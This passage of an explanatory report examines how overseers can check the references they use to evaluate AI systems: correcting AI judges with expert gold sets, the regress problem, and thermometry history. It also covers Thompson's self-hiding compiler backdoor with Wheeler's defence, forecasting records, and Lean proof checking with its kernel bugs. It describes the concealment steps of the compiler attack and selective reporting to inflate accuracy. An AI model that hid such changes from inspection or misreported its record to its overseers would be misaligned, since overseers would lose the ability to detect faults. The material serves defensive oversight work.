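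A keeper can make this trust easier to justify without releasing the questions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking of models should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any requirements used in grading but missing from the questions, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The keeper could also publish a hash of the whole test in advance. When the questions are retired and released, outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed them and look for mistakes, though people may have relied on the scores for years by then.

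### Correcting an AI judge with a gold set

Experts can label a few hundred outputs carefully, but an AI system may produce thousands a day. Many organisations therefore use an AI judge, though it may share the mistakes of the model it grades. A gold set of expert-labelled outputs can show how far off the judge is on average, so an overseer can correct its total.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. Its simplest form is an old technique from survey research. Suppose an overseer wants to know what share of a system's outputs are acceptable:

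1. The judge marks 10,000 outputs and passes 80% of them.
2. The overseer draws another 400 outputs at random from the same system. Experts label them, and the judge marks them too.
3. On those 400, the judge wrongly passes 8% and wrongly fails 2%. It therefore overstates the pass rate by 6 points.
4. The overseer subtracts this from the judge's figure, and the corrected rate is 80% − 6%, or 74%.

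The corrected rate is uncertain because another 400 outputs would have given a slightly different error. To calculate how uncertain, the overseer counts each wrong pass as 1, each wrong fail as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. These numbers have an average of 0.06 and a variance of 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The judge's verdicts on the large set have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The margin for a 95% interval is

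1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.16/10,000) = 0.031

The interval is therefore about 71% to 77%. If the overseer used only the experts' labels on the 400 outputs, the estimate would also be 74%, but the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26/400), or 0.043, and the interval about 70% to 78%. To get the narrower interval from experts alone, the overseer would need about 750 labels, so in this example the judge's 10,000 verdicts take the place of about 350 more expert labels.

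Extra verdicts from the judge add very little after that. If it marked a million outputs, the margin would shrink only from 3.1 points to 3.0, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold set. More expert labels or a better judge would help more.

#### What the correction depends on

The gold set must be a random sample from the same population as the large set. If the experts label only short outputs because those are quicker, they will measure the judge's errors only on short outputs, and the formula will still produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

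*The experts must label without seeing the judge's verdicts.* If they see them first and accept half of the judge's wrong passes, they will count 4% wrong passes instead of 8%, and the corrected rate will be 78%. The interval will run from about 75.5% to 80.5%, which is narrower than before and excludes the true rate of 74%.

The judge's designers must also stop changing it before anyone compares it with the gold set. If they adjust its instructions until it does well on those 400 outputs, it will do better on them than on other outputs. A team that wants to improve a judge therefore needs one labelled set for the improvements and another for the correction.

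#### When the system changes

A gold set is expensive, so overseers may want to reuse an old one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the simple correction then gives the wrong result if the system's quality has changed. In the example, the judge passes about 97% of good outputs and 31% of bad ones. If an update makes the system worse, so that only 50% of its outputs are acceptable, the judge will pass about 64% of all outputs. An overseer who subtracts the old 6-point correction will report 58%, which is 8 points too high.

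Lee and colleagues instead use a formula from medical testing that starts from the judge's two rates:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + *s* − 1) / (*s* + *g* − 1)

Here *g* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes and *s* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. In the example, *g* is 0.97 and *s* is 0.69, so a pass rate of 64% gives the right answer, 50%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. For the original 10,000 outputs, the second formula also gives 74%, but with a margin of 4.2 points, barely narrower than the 4.3 from the experts' labels alone. When half of all outputs are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time for this method to be more precise than using experts alone. The simple correction requires only 75% accuracy in that case, provided the gold set is current.

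Real judges don't always reach that standard. Lee and colleagues tried seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Expert-style correction with any of the seven was less precise than using the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena, so it is still worthwhile for someone who already has the judge's verdicts and would otherwise report them uncorrected.

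The second formula assumes that the judge passes good and bad outputs at the same rates as before. A new version of the system may make mistakes that are more persuasive, which the judge would pass more often, and the old gold set contains none of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such a mismatch can bias the result without showing up in the usual diagnostics, and that corrections become unstable when the gold set is small. An overseer should therefore label a new random sample after each major update, even if it has to be smaller than the first.

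Both methods correct the total but not the individual verdicts. Of the 8,000 outputs that the judge passed in the example, about 800 are bad, and the overseer doesn't know which. That may be acceptable for deciding whether to keep using a system, but if each output is a drug dose for a different patient, somebody still has to check them one by one.

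## Whether an anchor can be checked without another anchor

A gold set can correct an AI judge only if the experts who labelled it were right. A second panel could check the first, but then somebody needs a reason to trust the second panel. Philosophers call this the *regress problem*. It arises for every anchor, because whatever is used to check the anchor must also be checked.

### Where the reasons end

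The argument starts from the principle that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, anyone who applies this principle without exception faces three unwelcome outcomes, known as Agrippa's trilemma. For an overseer who relies on a library catalogue, they are:

- *The reasons stop.* The overseer trusts the catalogue because librarians audit it, and trusts the librarians for no further reason.
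- *They run in a circle.* The overseer trusts the librarians because their findings match the catalogue.
- *They never end.* Each auditor has another auditor.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, foundationalists accept chains of reasons that stop, coherentists accept chains that repeat, and infinitists accept chains that go on forever.

*The Regress Problem* reports that supporters of infinitism, which sounds like the least practical option, find endless chains less troublesome than they seem. A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose each auditor has a 95% chance of being sound if the next auditor up is sound, and a 50% chance otherwise. In a chain with five links, the first auditor has a 91% chance of being sound if the last is certainly sound, and an 89% chance if the last is certainly unsound. With more links the difference almost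 vanishes, so the overseer hardly needs to know whether the last auditor is sound. But somebody has to estimate the 95% and the 50%, and those estimates need support too.

### Stopping where doubt stops

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* is an influential defence of ending the chain of checks somewhere. In *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, Wright (2004) dates the rough notes to the last eighteen months of Wittgenstein's life, after discussions in 1949 about two papers by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore claimed to know obvious things, such as that he had two hands, and offered them as proof that an external world exists. Wittgenstein thought "I know" was the wrong expression. In a remark quoted in lecture slides from the University of Hong Kong, he calls his certainty about his hand "a foundation for all my action".

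Wittgenstein compares the certainties that a check relies on to the hinges on which a door turns. Someone who doubts a catalogue entry and looks for the paper takes for granted that they can read, that words mean what they meant yesterday, and that printed text doesn't change on its own. If they doubted all of this at once, they couldn't carry out the check. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, consider this idea groundbreaking as a response to radical scepticism, the view that people know little or nothing about the world.

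Wittgenstein's point that doubt has to stop somewhere gives less help to an overseer who wants to stop checking at the catalogue, because it doesn't show that the catalogue is a good place to stop. People can doubt a catalogue and still look for the paper, so the catalogue isn't a hinge in his sense.

A more serious objection is that hinges may protect prejudice. A forum post, *Reading Wittgenstein's On Certainty as a Whole*, stresses that children inherit their hinges by believing adults, without first examining what they are told. A child could learn in the same way that members of some group always lie, and would then have a reason to dismiss anything those people said in their own defence. *On Certainty* also shows how a mistaken belief about the future can feel secure. It treats as settled that people can't get to the moon, but they got there 18 years after Wittgenstein died.

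Wittgenstein accepted that hinges can change. He compared them to a riverbed, which guides the water but slowly shifts, so people may later test a proposition they once used to test others. He also imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and wrote that in a dispute with them, reasons eventually give way to persuasion. The riverbed comparison explains how certainties change, but not how people could notice that one of their own certainties should change.

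Computer security also rests on unproven assumptions, but engineers write them down. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar because it was on a list of trusted certificate authorities. An institution that oversees AI can likewise record which sources it assumes to be sound and what would lead it to reconsider. A written list still leaves out assumptions that nobody recognized. A browser's list of trusted authorities, for instance, doesn't include the compiler that built the browser.

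### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

Mutual support has a better record than the word "circular" suggests. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, describes a problem that early scientists faced:

1. They wanted to measure temperature, which they couldn't observe directly.
2. They could observe the height of a liquid in a tube and infer the temperature from it.
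3. The inference required a law that relates height to temperature.
4. To test that law, they needed to know the temperature already.

The choice of liquid greatly affected the reading. If scientists marked the freezing and boiling points of water on mercury, alcohol and water thermometers and divided the space between the marks evenly, the mercury one might read 50°C while the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C.

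Even the boiling point of water was unreliable. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists got a steadier reference from the steam above boiling water at a set pressure.

De Luc also tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing ice-cold and boiling water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, an equal mixture should have read 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, and alcohol read 33.7. But his calculation relied on the unproven assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they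 were lower.

#### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, by checking only whether those of the same type agreed with one another when he changed something that shouldn't affect their readings. He called this agreement *comparability*.

| Type of thermometer | What Regnault changed | Largest difference reported | Readings |
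|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | The kind of glass | 6.5°C | 360.5 and 354.0 |
| Air | The density of the air | 0.3°C | 339.7 and 339.4 |

The test assumes only that a thing has one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same place, at least one is wrong, and Regnault could tell this without knowing the true temperature. An overseer can test a reference the same way, such as by looking up a paper by its title and then by its identifier, or by giving an expert the same case twice. If the answers conflict, the overseer has found a fault without consulting anything else.

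Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If air expanded unevenly as it warmed, all air thermometers could be wrong together. According to NYU's notes, Regnault never showed that air expands evenly, and his tests went up to only about 340°C. The test might also have produced no winner, if every type had failed or if two had passed but disagreed with each other.

Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. They were good enough for this despite their flaws, because the tubes held little air and stayed at temperatures where mercury and air thermometers agreed well.

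### When correction helps and when it entrenches an error

Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. People start from knowledge they can't prove, use it to build something better, and then use the result to correct what they started from. Chang, for example, can see the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. Similarly, people first trusted simple heat-detecting instruments because they roughly agreed with touch, and later used them to show that touch could be wrong.

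NYU's notes on the book's later chapters include a case from Daniel Fahrenheit's work. He wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. Chang suggests repeating the experiment, each time bringing the vessel to the temperature of the last mixture. Suppose the liquids would settle at 60°C by themselves, and the vessel pulls the result a fifth of the way towards its own starting temperature:

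1. The vessel starts at 50°C, and the mixture settles at 58°C.
2. The vessel starts at 58°C, and the mixture settles at 59.6°C.
3. The vessel starts at 59.6°C, and the mixture settles at 59.92°C.

Each round removes four-fifths of the error, even though nobody knew the answer beforehand. But if the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the readings will settle at 63°C and look just as stable. Repetition removes the vessel's error because each round changes the vessel, but the thermometer's error remains because every round uses the same thermometer.

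A different instrument might reveal that error. In the 19th century Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers, and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. None had been proved accurate at such low temperatures, but all gave about −40°C. The methods relied on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to share an error.

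#### Checking a handbook against its own copy

Correcting a source with something derived from it can make its errors harder to remove. Suppose a drug handbook has 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, and its editors check it against a chatbot trained on the handbook. The chatbot repeats 45 of the wrong entries and gets the other five right. It also gets 19 of the correct entries wrong, so the editors see 24 disagreements.

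If the editors accept the chatbot's answer every time, they fix five entries and spoil 19, leaving the handbook with 64 errors. If they look up the original drug trials for each disagreement, they fix the five and leave the 19 alone, so 45 errors remain. Neither method finds those 45, because the chatbot copied them. The list of disagreements can therefore make the handbook better or worse, depending on how the editors settle them.

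Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied a similar problem in 2,301 computer simulations. Simulated scientists sampled an artificial world and built small neural networks as theories of it. They could see how well a theory fitted the data they had collected, but not how well it described the world. They overestimated their own theories in every setup, and more so in complex worlds. When they preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, they discarded bad ones efficiently but explored less and missed better ones. Adjusting their habits to maximise apparent success made their theories describe the world less well.

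The model may exaggerate the danger, because its simulated scientists judge a theory by the same observations they used to build it, while real scientists can test a theory on new data. But the model does fit an overseer who tests a reference only on questions the reference has already answered well.

#### Measuring something nobody has defined

Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that epistemic iteration works for all measurement, including tests of smell. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, accepts that circular definitions can be useful early on but gives an example where progress is doubtful. In the dictator game, one person decides how much money to give to another. Many researchers treat the amount as a measure of generosity, but few of them define generosity independently of the game's result. Scientists studying temperature,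 by contrast, kept revising their idea of it as their instruments improved. If "generosity" means whatever the game measures, no result could show that the game measures it badly. The same would be true of a test of AI "reasoning" whose designers defined reasoning as a high score on the test.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

Sometimes a fault is deliberate and its author has arranged for the usual inspection to miss it. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, demonstrated this with a *compiler*, a program that translates the source code people write into an executable, the form a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an older compiler to build each new one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes an attack that uses this dependence:

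1. Thompson changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
2. He added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He built this compiler and installed it as the official one.
4. He deleted both changes from the source code.

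The source code was then clean, but the official compiler would insert the attack into every new compiler people built with it from that code. A reader of the source code has the same difficulty as the monitor in Li and colleagues' argument, because an honest compiler and a subverted one can have identical source code. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't write entirely themselves.

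Rebuilding the compiler with the official version doesn't help. Someone could study the executable instead, but this is impractical for a commercial compiler, and Thompson had also altered the tool that displays executables in readable form. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and that the group never detected it.

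### Checking with a second compiler

Wheeler's technique uses a second compiler that somebody else wrote. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have built itself from its published source code. The check then has four steps:

1. Use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler's source code. Call the result the first build.
2. Use the first build to build the same source code again. Call the result the second build.
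3. Compare the second build with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.
4. If they are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source code. If they differ, find out why.

The first build will almost certainly look different from the suspect compiler, since two compilers rarely translate a program the same way. But if nothing has been subverted, both follow the same source code, so they do the same thing. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. Here the output is a compiler, so the first build and an unsubverted suspect compiler must produce identical copies when they translate the same source code. A subverted compiler contains extra code that isn't in the source code, and the second build won't have it.

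Wheeler proved this formally and tried the technique on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small one containing a deliberate attack. The proof requires that the second compiler handle the same programming language and that the suspect's source code describe a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an ordinary bug or a missing record of the settings used. Wheeler therefore recommends first checking that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself.

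#### What the overseer still has to assume

The second compiler could be subverted too. What happens then depends on the attack:

| Suspect compiler | Second compiler | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Match |
| Subverted | Honest | Mismatch |
| Honest | Subverted, but the attack ignores this source code | Match |
| Subverted | Subverted in a different way | Mismatch |
| Subverted | Subverted in the same way | Match, and the attack goes unnoticed |

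After the check, a user no longer has to assume that the suspect compiler is honest, only that the two compilers aren't subverted in the same way. This assumption is weaker because it can be true even if both compilers are malicious. Repeating the check with a third or fourth compiler weakens it further, since an attacker would have to subvert them all.

Wheeler considers an objection based on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written separately to do the same job tended to fail on the same inputs. Such shared mistakes matter when people rely on a majority vote among programs. Wheeler replies that an attack that copies itself takes clever, deliberate work, so two teams are extremely unlikely to produce the same one by accident. This is a good answer for accidents, but someone who can bribe or break into both teams could still plant the same attack in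 both programs. The computer that runs the check and the program that compares the files must also be free of anything that would change the result.

A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. An attacker could have left the secret password in plain view in the source code, and the check would still find a match. Somebody has to read the code, but after a match they can rely on it to learn what the compiler does.

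Few references allow such an exact comparison. Two honest encyclopedias will describe the same beetle in different words, so a difference between them proves little. The technique suits calculated references, such as a table of drug doses worked out from trial data by published rules. A second team could write its own software, apply the rules to the same data and compare every number. If the tables match, a fault in the first team's software is unlikely, but any errors in the trial data would affect both tables.

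### What to ask for instead of proof

Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, judges theories of justification partly by whether they make justification too easy or too hard to get. Requiring proof makes it too hard, because even the air thermometer would have failed that test. But if any starting point is acceptable, justification becomes too easy, since the people who consult the oracle also have a starting point.

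It is reasonable to require some way of finding an anchor's errors. The anchor's keepers should be able to name a result that would make them stop relying on it, and should regularly look for that result with a method that doesn't share the anchor's likely faults. They should also settle disagreements with fresh evidence, as the handbook's editors did when they went back to the drug trials. A catalogue can meet this standard, but an oracle whose followers explain away every failed prophecy doesn't.

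For example, testers can search a catalogue for titles they invented. If they make up 300 in the style that language models use and find no matches, they can be 95% confident that the catalogue lists fewer than 1% of such titles. They hardly need another anchor to know that these papers don't exist, because they made up the titles themselves. They could repeat the test every few months with new titles, since the old ones might have entered the catalogue by then.

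## Outcomes and machine-checked proofs as references

Testing a catalogue with invented titles is one way to check a source without relying on another document. Overseers can also wait to see whether a prediction comes true, or have a program check a mathematical proof.

### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman rated track records highly, but a novice who can't judge an expert's claims seems equally unable to tell how many past claims were right. Goldman's answer is that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but easily able to check it at another. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only someone with specialised knowledge can say today whether it will happen, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up.

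If an astronomer keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice who doesn't understand her method can still conclude that it works. A novice can judge a repairer the same way, since anyone can tell whether an air conditioner runs again. Luck is a poor explanation when there were many possible answers. A guesser has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten yes-or-no questions right, but only one in 10,000 of picking the only medicine that works out of 10,000.

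False web pages about an eclipse can't change whether the sky goes dark, so an outcome still works as a reference when sources degrade, at least for people who see it themselves.

### Fixing the predictions beforehand

A source that keeps its own record can make itself look more accurate without lying about any single prediction. If it guesses at 200 yes-or-no questions, gets 100 right, and publishes only 90 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, it appears to be right 90% of the time. A developer could do the same with whole programs. If 1,000 programs guess at ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right, and the developer can show customers only that one.

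Somebody other than the source should therefore choose the questions. Before the outcome is known, they should also record the prediction, its deadline and the observation that will settle it. A published hash can prove that a prediction existed by a certain date, but it doesn't prevent selection, because the source could publish 200 hashes and later reveal only the predictions that came true. A register that counts every unrevealed prediction as wrong solves this problem. If the wording is vague, though, people can still argue afterwards about whether a prediction came true. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria".

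The record also has to be long enough:

| Correct predictions | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% |

These intervals assume that the predictions succeed or fail independently. A hundred predictions about the districts in one election may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single prediction would. A high success rate can also come from easy questions. If 90% of the events never happen, a program that always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time, so overseers should compare a source's success rate with that of such a rule on the same questions.

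### How well AI systems forecast

Unlike a fixed test, the answer to a question about the future can't leak into a model's training data, because it doesn't exist yet. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models' forecasts according to when their training data ends. Knowing that date isn't enough to rule out a leak if the model can search the web, because it may find an article written after the event. It is safest to ask the question before the outcome is decided.

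Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, competes with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores, where 0 means that the two teams did equally well and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
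|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The result is therefore not evidence that the professionals are better, but the sample is also too small to show that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The result depends heavily on which bots are included, because the summer team consisted of the top ten, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

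Other tests had similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its own benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. By September, an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

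Goldman allows a novice to extend trust from proven experts to the people they train. Extending trust from one version of an AI system to the next is less safe, because an overseer who relied on the mid-2025 scores would have badly underestimated the 2026 bots. According to Alexander, it is not yet known how much AI forecasters' performance drops on less traditional questions.

### A counterexample that readers can check

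People can check a mathematical claim without waiting for an outcome. In July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial rules, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a rule stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the rule sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that the rule must then be reversible, so that no two points anywhere end up in the same place.

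The counterexample turns three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) lists three inputs that all give (−1/4, 0, 0), including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). For the second of these, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two formulas take only a few more lines to check. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer by hand, but algebra software can do it.

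Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the example was far harder. For the determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients must vanish, but a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. An overseer can accept the result without knowing Fable's error rate, because the arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the formulas.

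### A proof too hard to check by hand

Few proofs are this easy to check. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about how many edges of a shape you need to walk along to get from one corner to another. On a cube, you never need more than three. Hirsch asked whether the number ever exceeds *n* − *d* for a shape with *n* flat sides in *d* dimensions, which for the cube is 6 − 3. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that requires slightly more. That left open whether some polynomial formula in *n* and *d* always limits the number of edges needed. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls trying to settle this question through an online collaboration in 2010.

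OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. Nobody can confirm the result by examining an example. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest shape in the proof has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

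Checking a proof in Lean involves four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, usually with the help of tools that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete object that leaves no step to the reader.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks that this object follows the rules of logic and proves that exact statement.

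The tools and libraries in the second and third steps total millions of lines of code and may contain mistakes. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the kernel has only about 5,000 lines, and the design requires people to trust only that part. A sound kernel will reject an invalid proof even if the proof's author is careless, dishonest or a model trained on false material.

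### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. It exploited a bug in the kernel and proved nothing, but Lean accepted it. Lean's creator describes the case in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Developers pushed a fix one hour after a colleague reported the bug.

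The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because of a different bug in a week-old version. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof that had fooled anyone, but they show that a second checker can help if users keep it up to date.

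Lean has since added more checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so con-leche's developers also translated it into another programming language, much as Wheeler used a second compiler. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to help check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

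An overseer may also lack the computing power to run the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and an outside mathematician's computer ran out of memory while checking it. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### Whether the statement means what people think

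A correct kernel can still certify the wrong theorem. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis wrote a statement that, in effect, required only that the sum of two primes minus the target be 0. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even target from 6 upwards. For a target of 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true even though it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

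Such gaps also occur without any intent to mislead. Xena looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code by early November. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For Lech's conjecture, a problem from 1960, the main theorem in the code was only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Knowing that a result comes with Lean code is therefore weaker evidence than knowing that Lean checked the specific statement.

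Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the intended one much faster than they could read the proof. The comparison is harder when the statement relies on long definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture uses more than 10,000 lines that are not yet in Lean's carefully reviewed mathematics library.

A machine-checked proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. If the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the two proofs differ. But an overseer who wants to know whether the written argument is sound, perhaps because other people will build on its methods, needs a separate check.

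### Where outcomes and proofs run out

Most questions that overseers face, such as whether a summary is fair, cannot be stated formally. Software is better suited to formal proof, but even there the proof covers a model of the world. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof about xv6, a small operating system. AI agents helped to write the proof, and the researchers did not have to inspect it. They still had to assume that their description of the processor was accurate, and they found a bug in the existing processor model that they used. They also warn that they proved one precise statement, not that xv6 has no bugs.

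An overseer can observe some outcomes directly, such as an eclipse, but learns about others, such as inflation or a distant election, from a statistics office or a newspaper. If those sources degrade, any track record that depends on them becomes less reliable too. A forecasting question should therefore name in advance who will observe the result.

Some predictions also change what people do. Suppose an AI system warns that a hospital pump will fail within a month, and the staff replace it. The pump never fails, but this doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Alexander lists a related problem among the open questions for AI forecasters. A conditional forecast estimates what will follow if something happens, and people can observe the result only if it does. For this reason, Goldman's test for a repair compares the treated system with untreated ones, and the treated system should recover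 faster.

### A treatment that takes five years to judge

Several of these obstacles apply at once to a medical recommendation. Suppose an AI system recommends a new drug to prevent heart attacks. On the standard drug, 10% of patients have a heart attack within five years. If the system is right, the new drug lowers this to 8%.

One patient's outcome provides almost no evidence about whether the new drug is better. A patient taking it is only 92/90, or 1.02, times as likely to stay well for five years if it is better as if it is not. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,200 patients on each drug. They would also have to assign the drugs at random, since doctors might otherwise give the new one to healthier patients. The answer would arrive in 2031 or later, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the AI system several times.

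The overseer could use an earlier outcome, such as blood pressure after three months. That arrives in time, but only older trials can show how well it predicts heart attacks, so the overseer is relying on the literature again. The overseer could also give the system patient records from 2021 and compare its advice with what happened next. But each record shows only what happened on the drug the patient took, and published results from those patients may be in the system's training data.

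Lean could verify that the software calculates the dose according to a written rule, but not that the rule is good for patients, so for today's decision the overseer has to use existing trials and the judgment of specialists. It would still be worth recording each recommendation now, with the system's version and the predicted risk, because nobody can reconstruct an honest record in 2031.

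## The people and institutions that maintain the reference

An overseer who must decide today about a drug whose effects take five years to judge will turn to specialists and published trials. Somebody has to keep those specialists in practice, correct the records, and decide which specialists and records to trust. Otherwise, these references gradually become unreliable.

### Do overseers lose their skill?

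The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that delegating work to AI wears away the competence that oversight needs:

1. People need expertise to notice when an AI system is wrong.
2. They acquire and keep that expertise by doing the work themselves.
3. Once the system does the work, they only review it.
4. The more work the system takes over, the less able they are to review it.

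A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, for example, may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article doesn't measure any such loss, but it cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots erred about 55% of the time when the automation failed, even though they had the information to catch the error. Those pilots may have still had all their skill but not used it. More flying practice might not fix this problem, which is called automation bias.

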